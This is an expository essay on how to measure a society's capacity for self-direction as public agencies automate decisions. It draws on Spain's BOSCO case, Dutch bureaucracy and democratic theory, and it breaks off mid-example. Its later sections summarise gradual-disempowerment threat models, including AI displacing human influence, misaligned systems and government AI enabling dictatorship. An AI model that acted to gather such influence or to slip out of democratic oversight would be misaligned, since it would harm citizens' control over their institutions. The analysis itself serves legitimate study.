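# Measuring a Society's Capacity for Collective Self-Direction Under Automated Decision-Making

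## What collective self-direction means and where automated decisions enter

Collective self-direction is a society's capacity to form common aims, act on them through accountable institutions, and revise what it has done. Elections, parliaments, courts, public agencies and a free press all contribute to it. Over the past few decades, public bodies have given a growing share of their work to software. Some programs make decisions outright, while others produce a recommendation, score or shortlist that shapes an official's decision. The term "automated decision-making" covers both. There is no accepted way yet to measure whether this change leaves a society more or less able to direct itself. Researchers have measured parts of this capacity, using different instruments in each discipline.

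### One refused claim

Spain gives poor households a discount on electricity, the *bono social*. Suppose a retired widow applies under the means test with an income above the ceiling. Her status may still entitle her to the discount, but BOSCO, the ministry's software, would automatically discard her claim. *Spain*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, describes applicants of this kind.

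People made the rules behind the refusal. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) retraced them in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), when it later heard a dispute over BOSCO. Parliament created the category of "vulnerable consumer" in a 2013 statute and left the conditions to the government. A decree of October 2017 set income ceilings, raised them for circumstances such as disability, and gave some groups, including pensioners on the minimum pension, the discount at any income. A ministerial order set the procedure. Voters could, in principle, hold somebody to account for each of these choices.

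Then somebody had to turn the decree into code, and this is where software begins to influence the outcome. Converting a legal condition into a test that a computer can run on a database takes judgment. For example, a programmer or analyst decides whether the program also checks a means-tested applicant for entitlement by status, perhaps without noticing that there is a choice. A clerk with both the decree and the widow's file could have moved her claim under the right heading.

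BOSCO leaves no room for a clerk's discretion. An employee of the electricity supplier enters the applicant's data, and the program reports only whether she meets the requirements, without giving reasons. The Tribunal Supremo found that suppliers only consult the result and must follow it. If the program cannot complete the check, the ministerial order requires the supplier to reject the application and pass on whatever explanation the program gave. An official in an older kind of benefits office might have telephoned the widow, asked for another document, or read the rule generously, but these steps would not change the result if the supplier's employee took them.

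People re-enter the process at the appeal, where the widow can complain to the consumer services. The state's lawyers relied heavily on the remedies open to her. They argued that her entitlement rests on the statute and the decree, so she need only prove that she meets the legal conditions, and how the program works is irrelevant. This is a reasonable answer for her own claim, if she can work out which condition she supposedly failed. But even if she wins her discount, the program will apply the same test to the next widow.

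Changing the program was a much longer process. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that had heard from several refused applicants, asked for the source code in September 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but withheld the code, and two courts upheld the refusal before the Supreme Court ordered disclosure in September 2025. Civio's allegation that BOSCO made errors is disputed. The judge at first instance thought it unfounded because the specification and test cases already showed how the program worked. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing further requests, including some about algorithms in social security and the public employment services.

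### From one claim to a society

The Tribunal Supremo held, on democratic grounds, that public authorities must explain their algorithms intelligibly so that citizens can know about, scrutinise and take part in public management. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, builds on a closely related idea. It defines collective self-determination as a society's ability to reach shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. This ability has a social half, in which citizens form, contest and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and a political half, in which institutions register what citizens want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results.

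Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat government as a loop to find where the capacity might fail. Citizens send in votes, comments, petitions and lawsuits (input); institutions weigh them and decide (processing); and the decisions go back to the public in a form that people can understand and dispute (feedback). BOSCO's bare refusal is a failure of feedback. Software can also damage the input stage. Officials who read public comments tend to take a well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and has made an effort. Once everybody drafts with AI, a well-argued letter no longer shows this, and officials can misjudge public opinion even though every letter expresses a real person's view.

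The working definition of collective self-direction adopts most of this but makes revision a separate part. Revising a policy could be counted as a way of acting on a shared judgment, but it is listed separately because it can fail when the other parts succeed. Spain set an aim, legislated for it, and by the end of 2018 had approved the discount for close to 1.5 million beneficiaries, but it took until 2025 to establish that an outside body could inspect the rule as the computer applied it. A measure based only on the country's ability to decide and deliver would have missed this difficulty.

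Under this definition, a measure of collective self-direction does not assess whether a society's aims are good. It also differs from a measure of state capacity, which is a state's ability to carry out its core functions and policies regardless of who chose them, so an efficient dictatorship may have a lot of it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues caution that organised and wealthy groups influenced government long before AI, so a fair comparison sets automated government against the unequal institutions that preceded it. They offer their loop as the institutional detail behind a broader argument about gradual disempowerment, the process by which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles.

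The word "aims" is important in the definition. *Agency for Sustainable Development* (Patil and Rovenskaya, 2024), a review for the United Nations Development Programme, distinguishes collective agency from collective action. It takes the distinction from *Collective capability and collective agency for sustainability* (Pelenc, Bazile and Ceruti, 2015), a study of how individuals came together to set up a grassroots organisation. A group has collective agency if it can define its common goals as well as pursue them, while collective action covers only the pursuit. A ministry, several electricity suppliers and the tax and social security databases are engaged in collective action when they combine to deliver a discount, and software may well improve it. Deciding who ought to count as vulnerable takes collective agency. A country could get steadily better at collective action while its collective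 agency declined, and statistics on speed and cost would record only the improvement.

Adding up individuals' agency does not measure collective agency either. Patil and Rovenskaya point out that collective agency does not follow automatically from the agency of a group's members, because it also depends on discussion, leadership and places to meet, and that the two sometimes conflict. A population of confident, capable people may have no way to decide anything together. *Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic* criticises existing indicators for mostly recording individual choice. It proposes measuring three dimensions instead: people's freedom to imagine things together, to organise around shared goals, and to achieve them.

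### Three forms of automation

Software enters public decisions in three main forms, which leave people with different amounts of room.

When rules are fixed in code, programmers write the conditions in advance and the computer applies them to each case. An official may still make the final decision. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch student grants office of the early 1980s, where the computer proposed a decision and the allocating officer accepted or rejected it, in practice by pressing a button.

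Scores and recommendations direct an official's attention or suggest an answer. France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, scores claimants in this way. La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups suing over the system, accuses it of targeting the most disadvantaged in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The fund published the current source code in January 2026. In the Netherlands, computers settled about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns, and rules for spotting possible fraud selected the rest for officials, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). Those officials exercised judgment only on the cases the software sent them.

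Some decisions go from data to outcome with no human involved. A Dutch speed camera photographs a number plate, a computer turns the record into a fine, and a person looks at the case only if the driver appeals. Such systems usually run on fixed rules too, so this category overlaps with the fixed-rules one, which is defined by how the program reaches its answer rather than by who can stop it. BOSCO is harder to classify because a person operates it. Spain's data protection agency nevertheless classed it in 2024 as an automated individual decision and rejected the idea that it was only a lookup tool. This seems right, because the test should be whether the person in the process can change the result. An indicator that records only whether a human is present will overstate how much control people have kept.

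### Where the discretion went

Officials who deal with the public have always made policy as well as carrying it out. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats in 1980. In his account, the routines of caseworkers, police officers and others in crowded offices effectively become the policy, because no legislature can foresee every case. Bovens and Zouridis give examples from Dutch student grants. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department turned down a student who had arrived by car.

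The office began using computers in the 1960s and automated one step after another. Automating a step meant standardising the steps before it, so staff had less and less room for judgment. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person considered a case only after a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, applicants enter their own data, and staff design, link and maintain the systems instead of handling individual cases.

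Automation moves discretion from caseworkers to system designers. Designers have to decide what a vague term means, which definition to use and which databases to connect, and each choice applies to every case. The designers of the student grants system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A caseworker who misread the same rules would have affected only their own cases.

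The new arrangement has clear advantages. A program does not treat people differently because an official saw them arrive by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, finds that the shift can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. The shift is also incomplete. In their later review, Zouridis and colleagues report studies in which Dutch inspectors kept acting strategically to protect their room for judgment, and others in which frontline discretion had become hidden. They limit their own claims to large agencies that process routine cases in bulk, and make none about schools or social work.

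Moving decisions from caseworkers to engineers makes democratic control harder to measure. Ministers and senior managers still formally approve what the engineers propose, but Zouridis and colleagues found that even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems from code that had accumulated over many years. Access to source code, which Civio spent seven years winning, may therefore be less useful in some systems than in others. A study that counts how often caseworkers depart from the computer's answer will also miss the influence of the people who programmed it.

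### What it takes to measure it

Researchers cannot observe collective self-direction directly, like intelligence or poverty, so they rely on indicators, which are observable quantities that serve as evidence of it. Operationalization means turning the abstract concept into indicators that researchers can collect and compare. An indicator has validity if it tracks what it stands for, and reliability if repeating the measurement under the same conditions gives the same result.

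The Spanish discount shows how easily a measure can lack validity and reliability. Suppose a researcher measures wrongful refusal, the hidden quantity, as the gap between the number of households that qualify and the number that receive the discount. AlgorithmWatch estimates that 4.5 million met the criteria, and 1.5 million were approved, which leaves a gap of three million. This gap has little validity as a measure of wrongful refusal because some people never heard of the scheme, some gave up on the paperwork, and some well-off large families probably did not bother to apply. The count of refusals, over half a million, comes closer but includes an unknown number of correct ones. Reliability is also doubtful. AlgorithmWatch's figures imply that a third of those eligible got the discount, while Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019)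 reports 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential ones, or a fifth. Different dates or different ways of estimating eligibility may explain the discrepancy, but a researcher who put the two figures in one time series would find a trend where there may be none.

An indicator can be perfectly reliable and still be a bad one. A ministry can count its refusals exactly every year without learning how many were mistakes. The more abstract a concept is, the more tempting it is to count what is easy. Patil and Rovenskaya reviewed existing indicators of agency and found its material side far easier to measure than the rest. They advised against combining its dimensions into a single number.

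Three narrower properties make the revision part of the definition easier to measure. Contestability is how far the people affected by a decision can challenge it, or the rule behind it, and get it changed, which takes more than a legal right to complain. Reversibility is how far people can stop or replace a policy or system, and repair its effects, with bearable effort and expense and in reasonable time. Retained expertise is the skill and knowledge that lets people judge, correct or take over a task that software now performs.

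All three concern the ability to correct course, because a correction needs someone who can raise the error, someone who can recognise it as an error, and a workable way to undo it. Strength in one does not make up for the loss of another. Dutch drivers kept their right to appeal against a fine, but the agency that issues the fines had little of the legal expertise that police and prosecutors once applied to each case. In the benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff who withdrew a wrong decision sometimes could not delete it and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate. Other agencies' computers used the output of these systems to make their own decisions.

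## Democratic theory: what has to be measured

Contestability, reversibility and retained expertise matter only if people ought to be able to correct what their government does. Democratic theorists give different reasons for thinking they should, and disagree about how much correction self-government requires. Researchers who start from different theories will therefore collect different facts.

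An imaginary case illustrates the differences. A freely elected parliament votes, after a public debate, to hand all benefit claims to a machine-learning system. Every year, senior caseworkers redo a random sample of claims. They estimate that the old benefits office got 6% of claims wrong and that the new system gets 2% wrong. However, nobody can explain why the system refuses a particular claim, not even the engineers who built it. In this respect it is more opaque than BOSCO, whose code was secret but contained rules that people had written.

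### Control of the agenda

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagines several hundred people who form an association and need a constitution. The member drafting it asks whether a few of the ablest members should make the important decisions. The others refuse, replying that some members may know more about an issue at a given moment, but nobody is so much wiser that their views should automatically prevail, and everyone can learn what they need to know.

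Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, derives five criteria for a democratic process from the assumption of political equality. Members of an association must have equal and effective opportunities to make their views known before it adopts a policy. Their votes must count equally. They must have a fair chance, within reasonable limits of time, to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences. They alone must decide which matters go on the agenda, and how. All or nearly all adult permanent residents must have these rights.

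To show why control of the agenda is essential, Dahl supposes that the largest property owners want to get their way whatever the majority thinks. They propose that general meetings vote only on matters an executive committee has placed on the agenda, and that only the largest property owners may sit on that committee. Every vote could then be free, equal and well informed, and the owners would still never lose. If the members have final control of the agenda, this cannot happen, and they can reopen any policy whenever they choose.

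This criterion is hard to observe because it concerns proposals that never reach a vote. Turnout figures and voting records cover only those that do. A researcher would have to start from attempts to change a policy and find out where each one stopped.

The vote on the benefits system seems to meet Dahl's criteria for participation and equal voting, and parliament can repeal the law. But suppose a member suspects that the system is too hard on part-time workers. She cannot draft an amendment, because nobody can state the rule the system applies. She can only propose to keep the system, scrap it or ask the engineers to retrain it. This narrows the agenda, although nobody intended it to. Members also voted with incomplete understanding, since they knew the error rate but not what the system treats as a sign of need. A supporter could fairly answer that legislators never knew how each caseworker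 reasoned either. This defends the original vote better than it defends later reviews of the policy, because a caseworker can at least answer questions during a review.

A chapter of *Deliberative Mini-Publics* uses all five of Dahl's criteria to assess how democratic small citizens' forums are, in particular deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue and answers survey questions. A whole state is harder to assess. Dahl thought that no state had ever fully met the criteria and that they sometimes conflict.

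Dahl's account of the institutions that a large democracy needs is closer to what a researcher could check. For example, he requires more than a right to seek independent information. Sources must actually exist outside the control of the government or any single political group, and the law must protect them. For the benefits system, this suggests looking for an outside body with the access and skill to test it, since a right to request documents would not be enough.

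### Contestation

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit bases his account of democracy on freedom. In the republican tradition he revived, people are free if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives unchecked. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Every state interferes in its citizens' lives by taxing them and making laws, so citizens escape domination only if they control what the state does.

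In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit sets three conditions for this control. Citizens must share in it equally. It must not depend on the goodwill of the government or anybody else, and it must be strong enough that people who lose out can reasonably blame bad luck rather than a hostile will. Voting alone cannot meet these conditions, because a large bloc of voters could win every election and ignore everyone else. Pettit therefore gives citizens a second role. They act something like authors of the laws when they vote, and as editors when they challenge particular decisions.

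His earlier book *Republicanism* (1997) argues that an effective challenge needs a basis, which means that officials have to decide for reasons others can examine. The challenger also needs a channel for complaining and a forum that gives the complaint a proper hearing, but has no right to win.

The benefits system does not give people an adequate basis for a challenge, even if the channels and forums are excellent. A claimant can still prove that she meets the legal conditions, as the Spanish state's lawyers argued about BOSCO. This works if the law sets a clear test, such as an income ceiling, but is less useful if the test is something like "genuine need", or if a group of claimants suspects a pattern that no single file would reveal. The system's accuracy does not help much, because the people it wrongly refuses cannot tell that they are among the two in a hundred. By Pettit's standard,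 people clearly lose control, and the loss falls mostly on those who were already badly placed to complain.

Complaint statistics are poor evidence of contestation in this sense. A low number could mean that people are satisfied or that they do not know what to complain about. Better evidence would be how many challenges changed a decision or a rule, and whether poorer claimants brought and won challenges as often as others.

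### Three voters and the reasons of a group

In *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and the political theorist Christian List count a group as an agent if it forms aims and beliefs and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Taking a majority vote on each question, as a parliament might, can fail to achieve this even with only three voters.

Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to recommend the benefits system. All three agree that they should recommend it if and only if the old office makes too many errors and the software would make fewer.

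| Member | Does the office make too many errors? | Would the software make fewer? | Recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but by majority vote the committee holds that the office makes too many errors, that the software would make fewer, and that these two facts would justify the software, yet it votes against the software. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The committee can follow the majority on the two reasons and recommend a system that two of its three members oppose, or follow the majority on the outcome and be unable to explain its decision with reasons that most members accept.

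Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent and complete group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, weighs all members equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. (Formal models of decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement settles the outcome whatever others want, start from similar conditions.) A group has to relax one of these requirements. *Group Agency* describes a procedure in which members take straw votes, notice when a new majority conflicts with an earlier one, and decide which judgment to give up.

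A parliament needs access to the reasons behind decisions to find inconsistencies in its own laws. Suppose parliament has declared in another law that caring for a relative counts as work. Nobody can tell by inspecting the automated benefits system whether it respects this. But an auditor could submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in whether the applicant cares for a relative, and check whether the answers differ in the right way. Such tests would restore part of parliament's ability to find inconsistencies without explaining the system, but they would miss any that nobody had thought to look for.

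*Group Agency* assesses a group's organisation separately for how accurate its judgments are and how much control its members have. The imaginary parliament has become more accurate but has given up some control, so an index that averaged the two could show no change.

### Decisions that a later majority can undo

In West Germany in the early 1980s, large protest movements opposed nuclear power and the stationing of new missiles, although elected majorities had approved both. In *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (1984), a volume on the limits of majority democracy, the German political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe took up the protesters' question of why people who lose a vote should accept the result. Part of the usual answer is that they may win the next vote and change the policy. They have less reason to accept a decision that nobody can undo, because winning later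 would be of little use to them.

Offe (2003), in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, describes the general method behind such arguments. Institutions rest on assumptions about the conditions they work under, and a social scientist can check whether those assumptions are true. Majority rule rests on the assumption that later majorities can revise earlier decisions. Radioactive waste is the standard counterexample, because it will constrain future generations for thousands of years however they vote.

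The German jurist Reinhold Zippelius (1987), writing in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, defends majority rule against the protesters' doubts. He concedes that a narrow and temporary majority has no special claim to be right, since the minority may later become the majority. He hopes that open public debate, with decisions that remain revisable, will correct mistakes in the long run by trial and error. This defence assumes that decisions can be revised, which Guggenberger and Offe questioned, so it is weakest for the decisions that worried them.

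People's willingness to accept losing a vote depends on more than the chance to revise the decision later. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, names a collective identity and people's calculations of their own interests as preconditions for outvoted minorities to accept majority decisions. A minority that always expects to lose may take little comfort in its right to seek a revision.

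Parliament may be able to repeal a law but not undo its effects. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, calls the power to correct a rule revisability and the power to undo its consequences reversibility. Neither guarantees the other. Consequences are strictly irreversible if no later choice can remove them, as with nuclear waste. They are irreversible in practice if a society could remove them but the cost is prohibitive. Andrae counts a cost as prohibitive only if it deters a society from an alternative it would prefer. The Palace of the Republic in Berlin was reversible by this test, because Germany paid more than €100 million to take it down.

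Parliament can repeal the benefits law in an afternoon. In the first year it can also reopen the old office, because the caseworkers are still around. After ten years many of them will have retired, including some of those who check the sample, and other agencies may have built their own procedures around the system's output. The society's capacity to change course will have declined even though neither the law nor the software has changed. This decline is hard to detect with a survey, because people seldom keep asking for an alternative they no longer think possible. Measuring how long reversals take gives more direct evidence.

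Legislatures also bind their successors on purpose. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, notes that constitutions make some laws harder to change, which can let a minority block a new majority. He accepts this for rules that protect the democratic process or ensure respect for individuals, but is more critical of entrenching economic policies and cultural traditions. He distinguishes deliberate constitutional limits from factual ones that arise as a side effect of political decisions. Dependence on software is usually such a side effect. Those who write a constitution have to argue publicly for binding their successors, but a ministry can let its last experienced caseworkers retire without any debate.

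### Government as a feedback loop

David Easton's *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) describes government as a system that takes in information, acts on it, and adjusts to the results. Easton divides the inputs into demands and support. Authorities turn these into decisions, whose effects change what people demand next and how far they support the system. Too many demands, or overly complicated ones, can overload it. Easton wanted to explain how political systems survive stress, but because dictatorships also survive it, a system's survival is not evidence that its society directs itself.

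Karl Deutsch, in *The Nerves of Government* (1963), took his model from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He compared governing to following a moving target, as an anti-aircraft gun does, and proposed four quantities to measure:

- **Load** is how far and how fast the situation changes.
- **Lag** is the delay between receiving information and acting on it.
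- **Gain** is the size of the correction that the government makes in response.
- **Lead** is how far ahead the government can accurately predict.

A government is more likely to succeed if load and lag are small and lead is large. A larger gain helps up to a point, beyond which the government overcorrects and has to reverse some of what it did. Suppose rents rise sharply and housing benefit no longer covers them. The load is the speed and size of the increase, the lag is the number of months before payments rise, the gain is how much they rise for a given increase in rents, and the lead is how far ahead the ministry forecast the increase. A researcher could estimate all of these from ordinary records.

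Deutsch was also interested in a government's capacity to learn, which depends partly on whether it has spare resources it can put to new uses. One of his definitions of power is the ability to get by without learning, so the powerful may lack any incentive to use this capacity.

By these measures the imaginary benefits system could well be an improvement, because it may react to new circumstances much faster than caseworkers. People also do not always need to understand how a system works to steer it, and most drivers cannot say how their engines work. But Deutsch distinguished feedback that keeps a system on course towards a goal from feedback that changes the goal. A thermostat provides only the first kind, since it keeps a room at a temperature that someone else has set. If parliament adopts a broader definition of need, it must get the benefits system to apply the new definition and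 then check that it does. A system trained on past decisions has no examples of the new policy to learn from, so somebody has to produce them. Self-direction has declined if making such a change takes longer than it used to, or if nobody can verify the result.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues credit their own loop to Easton and Deutsch among others, and they pay particular attention to the links between its stages. Their Toronto-led draft describes seven ways in which AI could disrupt the loop:

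- In public debate, people who consult similar models may come to express similar ideas, and agreeable private conversations with a chatbot may harden the views they already hold.
- In government, submissions written with AI may exceed what agencies can read, and plausible falsehoods may become far cheaper to produce than to correct.
- In accountability, nobody may be able to audit automated decisions, and a government that buys a frontier model may take on its developer's values along with it.
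- Across all stages, citizens may lose bargaining power as AI replaces their labour, thinking and participation.

The benefits system is an example of what the draft calls unauditable authority, in which opacity, the volume of decisions and barriers to access together overwhelm oversight. Much of this can happen even when the model works properly. For example, a million well-written, truthful comments could swamp an agency.

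The draft is more specific about how these failures happen than about how to quantify them, and Deutsch's variables could help. Comments per official would be one measure of load, and the time between a false message and its effective correction would be a measure of lag. In January 2024, for example, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire days before the primary, so a correction that took a week would have come too late. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also acknowledge that cheaper communication may make new institutions possible, so a measure should record improvement as well as decline.

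### Giving decisions away

A general objection is that the benefits case involves no loss, because Parliament chose the system, and choosing a better decision-maker is itself a way of directing one's affairs. People do this when they follow a doctor's advice, and parliaments do it when they let a central bank set interest rates. Joseph Raz gives this view a philosophical basis in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would.

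American lawyers have had a similar argument about unelected agencies. Kahan (1999), in *Democracy Schmemocracy*, argues that "democracy" cannot settle whether a legislature may delegate its powers, because the word stands for several competing ideas. Someone who objects to the benefits system only because nobody elected it would have to object to most of the civil service too. Kahan's point is a good reason not to treat every delegation as a loss, but it does not show that all delegations are alike.

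On the opposing view, handing over a decision is an exercise of self-direction only while people can take it back. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, devotes two chapters to guardianship, the idea that those who know best should rule. He allows a people to delegate decisions, even to undemocratic bodies, as long as it can take them back. A people that gives up this power loses final control of the agenda. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up every use of his freedom after that one act.

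The two sides agree about delegations that a people can easily revoke. They disagree about permanent ones, where the second view better fits the idea of a continuing capacity. A society that votes to give up all future votes on a subject directs itself that day, but can no longer do so on that subject afterwards. A lasting commitment can still be consistent with this view if, like a constitutional guarantee of free elections, it restricts later majorities in order to preserve their power to choose.

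Much of the dispute about any actual system is therefore about whether people could take the decision back, which is a factual question. To do so, Parliament needs the legal power, a way to notice that the system has gone wrong, and someone else who can do the work. These conditions can stop holding over time, so a researcher would have to check them more than once.

Some philosophers would question whether revocability has any value of its own. Richard Arneson, in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), treats political institutions as tools and judges them by their results. On this instrumentalist view, nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. If the office handles a million claims a year, the new system saves 40,000 people from a wrong decision. It would take a very good reason to give this up for better explanations, and anyone who puts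 self-direction first should admit that doing so may lead to many more wrong decisions.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) grants that some people know better than others but denies that this alone entitles them to rule. Other critics of instrumentalism doubt that there is a neutral standard for good results. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) notes that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise. In the benefits case, the two-in-a-hundred error rate measures how often decisions differ from those the senior caseworkers would have made. If parliament comes to think that the caseworkers' idea of need was too narrow, that rate won't show how many decisions are wrong by the new standard. Even an instrumentalist has a reason to want decisions that people can reverse, since a system that works well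 now may do worse when conditions change.

An automated benefits system does some of the work of governing as well as carrying out tasks. Deciding one claim is a task, but a system that decides every claim under a vaguely worded law also settles who counts as needy, much as Lipsky's caseworkers made policy through their decisions on individual cases. People can therefore give up some of the work of governing even when they mean to hand over only tasks. A measure of self-direction has to cover such systems without assuming either that they are harmless tools or that they have taken over government.

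The table below pairs each requirement with something that a researcher could observe, and with a way in which the observation might mislead.

| Requirement | Something observable | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal participation, voting and inclusion (Dahl) | Voting and submissions by social group; adult residents without a vote | Equal numbers may have unequal influence |
| Informed understanding (Dahl) | Independent test results available before the vote | Members may not read or understand them |
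| Final control of the agenda (Dahl) | Attempts to change an automated rule, and the stage at which each one stopped | Some people give up before making a proposal |
| Control through contestation (Pettit) | Challenges that changed a decision or a rule, by income of the challenger | Few challenges may mean satisfaction or ignorance |
| Consistent group reasons (List and Pettit) | Agreement between parliament's stated reasons and the system's answers to test claims | Testers find only the conflicts they look for |
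| Revisable decisions (Guggenberger and Offe) | Time, money and staff needed to return to another method | Estimates may be wrong until somebody tries |
| Timely correction (Deutsch) | Time from the first evidence of an error to a change in practice | A fast correction may serve an outdated goal |
| Ability to change goals (Deutsch) | Time from a new aim in law to a verified change in decisions | Governments may avoid changes that they expect to be hard |
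| Working links between input, decision and feedback (Easton; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Public submissions that led to a change or a reasoned reply | Officials may cite comments that had no effect |
| Revocable delegation (Dahl) | A legal power to withdraw the system, and a recent trial of the replacement | A short trial may not reveal long-term dependence |
| Good outcomes (Arneson) | Error rates for each group of claimants, by an independent standard | The standard may contain the mistake |

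## Formal models of who decides

A society can take back a decision it has delegated only while it still has the means to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without a formal model, that AI could erode these means even if nobody intends it. Other researchers have since used the mathematics of voting and of communication to quantify influence over decisions.

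### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states provide people with a fair amount of what they want. People deliberately control these systems through votes, laws, strikes and purchases, and the systems also depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs people to pay taxes, serve in its army and staff its offices. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Even a dictator needs the support of the police. Institutions therefore have a reason to treat people tolerably well, whether or not anyone can vote.

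Firms and states depend less on people when machines do the same work more cheaply. Competition speeds up the change because those that hold back fall behind. People's deliberate control over institutions weakens as well. A strike by caseworkers would once have stopped benefit payments within days, but it would do little to disrupt a ministry that runs on software. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI can pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Losses in one area also spread to others, for example when companies spend their profits from AI on lobbying against regulation. Eventually people can no longer influence outcomes or command resources, and may be unable to recover. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its operators ask.

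The closest historical parallel Kulveit and colleagues offer for states is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. It needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to bargain with them, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might be in a similar position. This is a tendency with exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

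### Objections

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let the state restrain the economy, and public opinion restrain both, can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend for money on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

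*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, points out that people can live on capital as well as wages. AI advisers could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. It predicts that power will end up with a few owners and officials, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want. In the discussion beneath the essay, Jan Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal ownership may bring no control. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of a king who has no say in how to spend it. Another reader objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution, not gradually.

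This dispute matters less for collective self-direction than for the fate of humanity. If a few dozen owners and heads of government keep control, almost everyone else loses their share in directing society, even though machines have not taken over.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might serve them better. Kulveit replied by asking whom the system would be aligned with. Even with good alignment, who governs would depend on the answer. Government AI that served the state as an institution could leave ministers rubber-stamping its decisions, while AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

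In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that the feedback loops in such scenarios only make matters worse, whereas real societies resist, organise and fight over new technology. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and people who expect to lose influence to AI may start movements against it long before they have lost much. This makes a smooth decline less likely but does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think states could use AI surveillance to prevent unrest. A fair measure should count successful resistance as well as lost influence.

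Finally, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process may leave time to deal with problems as they appear. That depends on somebody noticing them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation (as a sign of whether people can still understand it). None of these directly measures who decides. Laws can become complicated for reasons unrelated to software, and a growing AI share of GDP could reflect people using AI tools to get more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

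### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe a decision-making body by its decisive coalitions. *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2024) gives the standard definition: a coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group ranks that option higher, regardless of what everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

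Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. People may lose their places in the decision (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain places (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may influence which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

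To illustrate the metrics, suppose Alma, Bruno and Clara, the committee members who disagreed about the benefits system, now decide difficult claims by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a claim, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two human members. The ministry then changes the procedure so that an AI system recommends approval or refusal, and its recommendation stands unless all three officials oppose it.

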